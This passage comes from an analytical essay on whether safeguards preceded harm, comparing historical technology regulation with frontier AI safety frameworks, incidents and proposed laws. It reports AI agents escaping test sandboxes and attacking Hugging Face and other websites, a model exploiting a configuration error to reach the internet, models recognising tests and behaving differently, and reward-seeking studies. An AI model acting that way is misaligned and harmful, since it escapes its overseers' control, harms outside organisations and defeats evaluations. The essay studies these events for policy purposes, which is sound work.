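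Katzman (1988) reviewed *Searching for Safety* more sympathetically, but doubted that more wealth always makes people safer in a country that is already rich. People in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. Katzman thought anticipation worked best for familiar technologies whose failures were not catastrophic, and resilience for unfamiliar ones. This does not cover the hardest case, an unfamiliar technology whose first failure might be catastrophic. Morone and Woodhouse's approach fits that case better, because if regulators can limit the damage from a mistake, people can keep experimenting and learning as Wildavsky wanted.

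### The red flag laws

Britain's laws on steam-powered road locomotives are the usual example of misguided caution, but the 1865 law was partly a response to fatal accidents. It limited the vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Some of the engines weighed 12 tons or more, and members of Parliament worried about frightened horses and collisions.

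The rules made some sense for a 12-ton steam engine. But Parliament applied the same speed limits to the much lighter petrol cars that arrived in the 1890s. A drive from London to Brighton, a little over 50 miles, would legally have taken at least 13 hours. In 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles from the old rules and allowed them up to 14 miles an hour. Motorists drove to Brighton that November to mark the new law. Parliament had already dropped the national requirement for a red flag in 1878, though somebody still had to walk in front of the vehicle. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) says the run is often mistakenly remembered as a celebration of the end of the flag.

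It is less clear how much harm the laws did. Critics blame them for Britain's late start in making cars, while other historians think they mattered little and attribute the late start to cheap coal and good steam engines. Regulation even helped road steamers at first. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, writes that their number grew faster after the first Locomotive Act of 1861, because it gave them legal recognition and freed them from unfair tolls.

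The danger was also real. Motor vehicles now kill more than a million people a year worldwide. A four-mile-an-hour speed limit would prevent most of those deaths, but almost nobody would accept it.

The clearest mistake was leaving the speed limits in place for three decades while the vehicles changed. Safeguards, like technologies, can become entrenched, especially when somebody profits from them, and railway and carriage companies had good reason to want slow competitors. By contrast, the American guidelines on recombinant DNA began to loosen after less than three years because scientists were testing whether they were needed.

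Road locomotives also met Morone and Woodhouse's two requirements for ordinary trial and error. A collision might kill a few people, but everyone else could learn from it, and they found out about it the same day. Parliament could have allowed higher speeds on a few roads and counted the accidents. Nobody could have tested an uncontained reactor beside a city in the same way.

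## Which frontier AI safeguards came before serious harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whether their safeguards came first depends on the harm. AI companies promised protections against biological weapons before anyone, as far as the public knows, had used a model to help make one. Most protections for vulnerable chatbot users came after some of those users had died.

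Anthropic's first safety policy (2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) set a lower threshold of at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. No single incident clearly meets either definition, so every safeguard against an AI catastrophe has so far come before the first one.

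That test is easy to pass, so the table below uses a lower threshold and counts a death or a successful attack on an outside organisation as serious harm. If a safeguard failed but no such harm followed, the event was a near miss.

| Harm | First safeguard or promise | Stronger protections | First serious harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with a model's help | September 2023 | May 2025 | None known | Came first, need unproven |
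| Cyberattack by people using a model | September 2023 | April 2026 | Reported August 2025 | Promise came first, stronger protections came after |
| Loss of control over a model | September 2023 | August 2026 | July 2026 | Early safeguards failed, stronger ones followed |
| Injury to chatbot users | August 2022 | September 2025 | Reported March 2023 | Mostly reactive |

The third column is there because a promise to add protections later does not protect anyone yet.

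### How a frontier safety framework works

Anthropic made the September 2023 promises in the first frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer ties specified model capabilities to specified safeguards. OpenAI published its own framework that December, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

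Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 covered models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as one that only plays chess. Level 2 covered the models of the day, which might give some information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reached level 3 if it met either of two thresholds:

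- it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks
- it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, by succeeding at half of a set of test tasks

The company then had to test for these abilities while it trained a model, which was supposed to give early warning. Anthropic planned to test each time a model's effective computing power grew fourfold, and to design the tests so that a model showing no warning signs would need at least six times its current computing power to become dangerous. The next test would then come when the model had no more than two-thirds of the computing power it would need to become dangerous.

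Anthropic had to secure a level 3 model well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make it work. It could release the model only if experts tried hard to get dangerous help from it and failed. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release if it could not meet these requirements in time.

This design is a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma. A company can choose its response early and wait for evidence before carrying it out, but the evidence has to be good. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not make confident predictions that far ahead. It judged that none of these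 lapses had added much risk.

The promises have also become weaker. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse dangerous models of its own. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Firstpost reports that it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In April 2026 it added that it was still free to pause.

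GovAI, a British research organisation, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that admitting these limits was better than leaving in place promises Anthropic would not keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic first used its level 3 protections in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. It had not established that the model needed them, but Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for more protection.

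The main addition was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read what users type and what the model writes, and block a narrow range of material on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", tricks that work on almost any dangerous question, rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers, and used the tricks they found to train better classifiers.

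The company also tightened security around the weights with more than 100 controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave its computers, which slows a thief even if the company doesn't know how the thief got in. In an invented example, if a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief who had already broken in would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give the security staff time to notice.

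The protections have limits. Anthropic designed them to stop criminals and other groups without a government's resources. Eight days before switching them on, it changed its policy so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The classifiers also use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions.

The activation is a clear case of a company acting before it had proof of danger, much as Paul Berg's committee did in 1974. Anthropic said that starting early let it test and improve the protections before it needed them. It is still uncertain whether Anthropic did need them. In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial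 that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to an AI model, including models without comparable classifiers, some of which anyone can download and modify. So comparing models with and without classifiers does not yet show that the classifiers have prevented any attacks, whereas comparing places with and without the safeguard did show its effect for thalidomide.

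### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's first framework also listed cyberattacks as a danger. Both companies trained their models to refuse many requests for help with hacking. Criminals got past these protections before the companies introduced stronger ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them.

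The companies then began restricting models before seeing a new kind of attack. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in December that OpenAI would plan as though each new model might pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so much better at hacking. It first gave the model, which later found the flaw in HAWK, to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

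The restriction therefore gave defenders about two months. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding them. The head start was hard to use. By autumn, the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, with 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. The restriction came before any known mass attack with a model this capable, but nobody yet knows how much damage it prevented.

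The largest theft involving an AI tool came in October 2026, when hackers hijacked one of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's own AI tools and took about $6.3 billion from the exchange. The loss is large enough to count as serious harm under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But the security executive Ori Segal argued that every step of the attack other than the hijacking could have been done without AI. The theft is therefore a poor test of safeguards on frontier models.

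### Models that got out of their test environments

Companies test new models in sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to have little or no access to the outside world. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, got out of a sandbox. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

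OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had reduced their other safeguards for the test. The isolation therefore mattered more than usual. OpenAI had not told the models to attack Hugging Face.

The attack on Hugging Face counts as serious harm on the smaller scale, because the agents broke into another company's systems. The sandbox was an anticipatory safeguard that failed. The attack was a warning about a larger loss of control rather than a catastrophe, since nobody is known to have died and OpenAI could still shut the agents down. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, describes five levels of severity for loss of control, with the third and fourth separated by whether people can still reverse what is happening. By that test the July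 attack was probably at level 3, although the researchers also associate real harm with level 4.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also had a gap, because it required safeguards during development only for a model that reached "Critical" capability. A model with "High" capability needed them only before release. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, but did not decide until 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking ability. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The models had done harm during development before OpenAI had placed any model at the level that required safeguards at that stage. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

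OpenAI introduced its next safeguards in response to the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, stronger sandboxes and much wider monitoring. Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

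On 20 September another model, which was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web, exploited a configuration error and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had assumed the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would notice if it did. The monitors did notice, and OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models until 1 October.

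The available evidence suggests this was a near miss. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about it. A failed hacking attempt would also count as a near miss, but a more serious one.

### Containment after the incidents

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes, to find weaknesses first. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that these models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Unlike reactor engineers, OpenAI can repeat these tests as often as it likes, as long as an outer barrier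 holds.

A new OpenAI system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output from frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November publication, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

A model must also pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before its public release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet these standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that teaches a model by rewarding success. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as the 1938 drug law did on drug makers, but AI developers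 would still judge their own evidence.

In August, Axios reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during tests and internal use. It described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model had also acted against a real software project, though the institute said this caused no harm. On the published evidence, these were near misses, although some wasted other people's time.

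All of these containment rules followed real incidents. They came after a model had attacked an outside organisation but before there was a model that nobody could stop, so whether they were reactive or anticipatory depends on which of these counts as the serious harm. They belong in the same middle category as the French boiler rules, except that OpenAI learned mainly from its own accidents.

### People harmed by chatbots

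The earliest safeguards for chatbot users were general filters. In August 2022 OpenAI released one that could detect text encouraging self-harm. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after about six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. The app did not use a frontier model. After his death, its makers added a message directing users to help.

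In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died that April sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. In October, California passed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. OpenAI announced further protections for teenagers in October 2026, according to its *Safety* news page.

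It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death because many of those who died were already unwell, and OpenAI has denied responsibility in court. Someone who wants stronger evidence might date the first serious harm later than 2023. The parental controls and the California law would still be reactive, because companies and lawmakers adopted them in response to reported deaths.

The frontier safety frameworks did not help much here because they focused on much larger disasters. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that they have no explicit triggers for serious psychological harm to vulnerable people who use a model for a long time. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, but in April 2025, according to Fortune, the company stopped testing for it before releasing models and said it would rely on its terms of use and monitoring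 instead. That test was mainly about elections and propaganda, so it might not have caught the problem anyway.

### Laws and the White House accord

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment before companies offer many AI services to the public. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that China's rules mainly cover content and security, not catastrophes. The main European and American measures on frontier models came later.

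| Measure | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applied from August 2025 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or be badly hurt |
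| New York's RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Six companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law is the first state law to require such audits. Reuters reported on 3 December the accord's deadlines and a plan to set minimum standards for companies' internal controls by the end of January.

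Lawmakers borrowed heavily from frameworks that the companies had written before any of the serious harms involving frontier models. The most forward-looking requirements are in the European code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who follow it must describe at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models will reach it.

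The European rules and the California law both applied before the attack on Hugging Face, so they were anticipatory for that kind of harm too, but they did not prevent it. A law that makes a company follow its own framework can protect people only as well as that framework does, and OpenAI's framework did not require enough protection during development. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from testing, and asked a court to order safeguards.

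## Whether the conditions for success hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI in December 2026 does not fully meet any of the six conditions that help an early safeguard succeed, when scored on the same scale as the 22 earlier cases. These scores are as rough as the earlier ones, and each comparison covers only one condition.

| Condition | Score | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Partly | Recombinant DNA, 1974 |
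| Safe tests | Partly | Chernobyl's low-power test, 1986 |
| Few actors | Partly | Fission secrecy, 1939 |
| Affordable alternative | Partly | Leaded petrol, 1925 |
| Little dependence | No | CFCs in refrigerators, 1987 |
| Authority to stop | Partly | Castle Bravo, 1954 |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, and that outsiders can't easily detect its development. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with four industries and finds that civil nuclear power is the closest parallel for catastrophic accidents,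 since one failure could do more damage than the whole industry could pay for.

### What researchers can predict

People understand fairly well how criminals could misuse a model. A model that finds flaws in software speeds up what attackers already do, and developers can measure how good it is at finding them. Such measurements have given some warning, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) collects several examples. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need level 3 protections, and it switched them on in May. In April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats.

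Researchers know much less about why a model might act against its developer's wishes. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. They took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of the same training run, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. This suggests that rewarding a model for good grades teaches it to please whoever gives them. Developers can watch for this tendency, but they can't use the result to predict which model will break into another company's computers, or when.

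*Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) contrasts AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to its probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and fix the design. When a model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. OpenAI partly concedes the point, calling rigorous safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

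Biologists were in a similar position in 1974, when Paul Berg's committee could describe a plausible harm but did not know whether it would happen. The big difference is that the biologists could study the same strain of *E. coli* for years. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a reassuring finding about one model may not hold for the next.

### Tests that a model can recognise

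Programmers could test their year 2000 repairs by setting a clock forward because the software could not distinguish a false date from a real one. AI models, however, can often distinguish a test from real use, so Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2025 that tests might underestimate the harm a model would do after release. They thought the effects of this ability had been harmless up to then.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it investigated the July 2026 test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. It replayed the scenario with newer models, which attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may behave better, or they may just be better at spotting a test. The original model attacked just as often when the institute told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, it often said that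 such an attack would be harmful, so asking a model what it would do can't replace observing what it does.

The tests themselves can also do harm. Chernobyl's operators and OpenAI had both weakened other safeguards to run a test. The test at Chernobyl destroyed the reactor, but OpenAI could shut its agents down and try again in a stronger sandbox. So testing is much safer for AI than it was for reactors, at least while people can still stop the models they are testing.

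Isolating a model more strongly, for example by removing its internet access, limits the damage it can do, but its developers then learn less about what it would do with access. The model may also detect more easily that the setting is artificial.

Small tests may also mislead because danger may not grow steadily with capability. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only in models capable of getting away with it.

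### A few leaders with followers close behind

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and their leaders have been unusually willing to talk about slowing down. In September 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. The next day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Altman agreed within hours. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on 30 November.

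Yet OpenAI has so far paused only on its own, and the companies have not announced a joint pause. The physicists of 1939 had the same problem, because each group expected the other to publish first. Research that Hatz reviewed suggests that races are particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. It also found that safety work can sometimes increase the risk by encouraging companies to release less mature systems sooner.

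Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avoid a simulated climate disaster only if their combined contributions reached a threshold. When nobody knew the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI developers don't know the threshold for disaster either.

A pause by the leaders would also gain only limited time. The best models that anyone can download are mostly Chinese and some months behind the leaders' models, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. In 1940 Gregory Breit's committee could control publication on fission because physicists needed journals, but a developer can publish a model on an ordinary website. Developers still need many advanced chips to train a frontier model, and several proposals in Hatz's review would control those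 chips much as governments control uranium.

### Who needs the next model

Most proposed safeguards would delay or restrict AI models that nobody outside the companies has used yet. Withdrawing today's models would be very unpopular, because more than a billion people use AI, but if a new model were held back as dangerous, customers could keep using their current one. In this respect, a limit on future models would disrupt the public less than the phase-out of CFCs, which people already had in their refrigerators.

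The companies depend on the next model much more than their customers do. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it has committed to spending about $895 billion in future years, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. Such plans seem hard to justify without much better models than it has now.

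This resembles leaded petrol, where drivers could have used alcohol blends but the companies behind Ethyl would have earned much less. Those companies stopped sales only after workers had died, whereas Anthropic has given up some time without a proven injury to the public. VandeHei and Allen report that it recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. This is a small concession compared with the spending commitments.

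Delaying frontier AI could also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay would mean that some patients die before a cure arrives. Using alcohol instead of lead in petrol would have cost drivers money, but it would not have delayed any cures.

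### Who can stop the work

The companies can stop their own models quickly. OpenAI built Control Room for this purpose and has paused work on its most capable models twice. But like the task force at Bikini, AI companies decide for themselves whether to accept a risk that mostly falls on other people. OpenAI's record is better than the task force's in one respect, because OpenAI stopped when it had evidence of danger.

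Outsiders now have a better view of these decisions. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. As announced, these arrangements let evaluators tell the public about a problem but leave the decision to stop with the company.

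The American government has more power than it first appears to have. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, describes the result as licensing in practice. The Surgeon General had no comparable power over leaded petrol in 1925. But Congress did not design export controls for judging whether a model is safe, and they are poorly suited to the problem OpenAI had in July, when models did harm before their release.

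Courts can act too, usually after the damage. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case over a tugboat without a working radio. Going without one was common, but the court still found that the owners had failed in their duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer might therefore lose a lawsuit even if it had been as careful as its rivals. That gives companies a reason to take precautions early, although a lawsuit could not compensate people for damage exceeding the company's assets.

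### Whether a law could arrive in time

None of the six conditions covers how fast the technology is moving. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly produce one usable line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. If AI could also do the research, each model might help build a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the risk of people losing control of AI might increase if it can build its own successors.

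The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Its forecasts can change a lot. Even the author who expected such AI soonest had earlier given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks without a new law after Amodei's September essay, but laws usually take longer than that. The bill that became the American drug law of 1938 spent five years in Congress, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years after the Act's first draft.

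In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a way to gain time: require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much delay this would produce. A 60- to 90-day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement would delay AI that matches the best human researchers by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of training would gain only two or three days, because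 its other research continues. These are middle estimates from a model with very wide uncertainty.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a very dangerous level of capability, in which case waiting 14 days for each would total 84 days.

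The closest precedent for this timing problem is the move to quantum-resistant encryption, where nobody knows the deadline and preparation may take longer than the time left. Cryptographers had replacement standards by 2024, but AI developers have no agreed method for keeping a much more capable model under control, so they would have to use any extra months to look for one.

### The dispute over regulating before harm

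Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments can gather evidence for a safeguard before any harm has happened, using simulations, tests in which experts try to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier technologies. For example, people did not have to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. But physicists understood how the bomb worked. The argument works better for cyberattacks, which developers can measure, than for a loss of control that researchers cannot yet predict.

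Their best historical example is the internet. Specialists were writing about weak computer security by 1976, when one article counted 339 computer crimes from 1974 with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread to 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines in a day. Policymakers still dealt mostly with individual incidents, and by the time businesses and the public were online, the insecure design was very hard to change. This is another case of the Collingridge dilemma, except that people had predicted the harm.

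However, the main examples in the California report are the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels, all cases where warnings were missed. Like the European Environment Agency's first volume, it can show that waiting is sometimes a mistake, but not how often. Its shorter list of successes includes seat belts and building codes, which mostly came after people had died. That may be why its recommendations are fairly modest. They are mainly for more disclosure by companies, independent checks and reporting of harm, which would be useful even if the worst fears turned out to be wrong.

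Other critics think talk of future danger mainly helps the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about the end of civilisation, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it.

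The companies' early frameworks support part of this complaint, because they dealt with catastrophes and had no triggers for harm to vulnerable chatbot users. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the person giving it. Kayser-Bril wrote in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Companies trying to avoid regulation would also be unlikely to ask for binding laws, unless they expected those laws to suit them.

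David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks the conditions for success hold for frontier AI. Amodei's November outline would require the waiting period, risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government block dangerous training or releases. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. He had also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

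Sacks has a point about costs, and Aaron Wildavsky made a similar point about expensive precautions in general. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies, as New York did when it limited its main requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which users can download and strip of their protections. Exempting small companies to protect competition might also exempt some of the models that most need attention.

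The rules could work even if Anthropic profited from them. DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he sees the conflict of interest as a reason not to let the company that is winning the race decide how fast everyone should go.

Some critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so one country could not slow down for long enough on its own. The disagreement is largely about how hard the safety problem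 is. Amodei's plan might be enough if solving it takes a few extra months, but would fail if it takes ten years, even if every company obeyed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want to halt frontier development, and they warn against waiting for a disaster to make that possible. They answer "Maybe" to their own question about warning shots. They argue that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any useful warning would have to come from a weaker AI. People could then blame the criminal who misused that AI, or decide that the remedy was smarter AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a disaster to help only if officials already have a plan, a view close to John Kingdon's account of policy windows.

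Events the following year partly matched what they had written in August 2025. People could still shut down the models that escaped, and Congress passed no law in response. But the reaction was stronger than the "collective shrug" they had described, since OpenAI paused training and California took the company to court.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with nearly all of this. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They prefer resilience, such as better defences against hackers and more ways to notice and recover from failures. They think trying to keep powerful models in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

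The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this view because the models involved did harm while OpenAI was still testing them, before they had spread through the economy. But slowing the leading companies would not protect anyone from the downloadable models a few months behind, so better defences would be worth having under any of these plans.

Mengesha thinks companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing a disaster and contain too little about how companies and governments would work together if prevention failed. He proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what they would do in particular emergencies. Officials could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans before an emergency. Companies would probably resist, because a published plan would make it harder to choose a cheaper response later.
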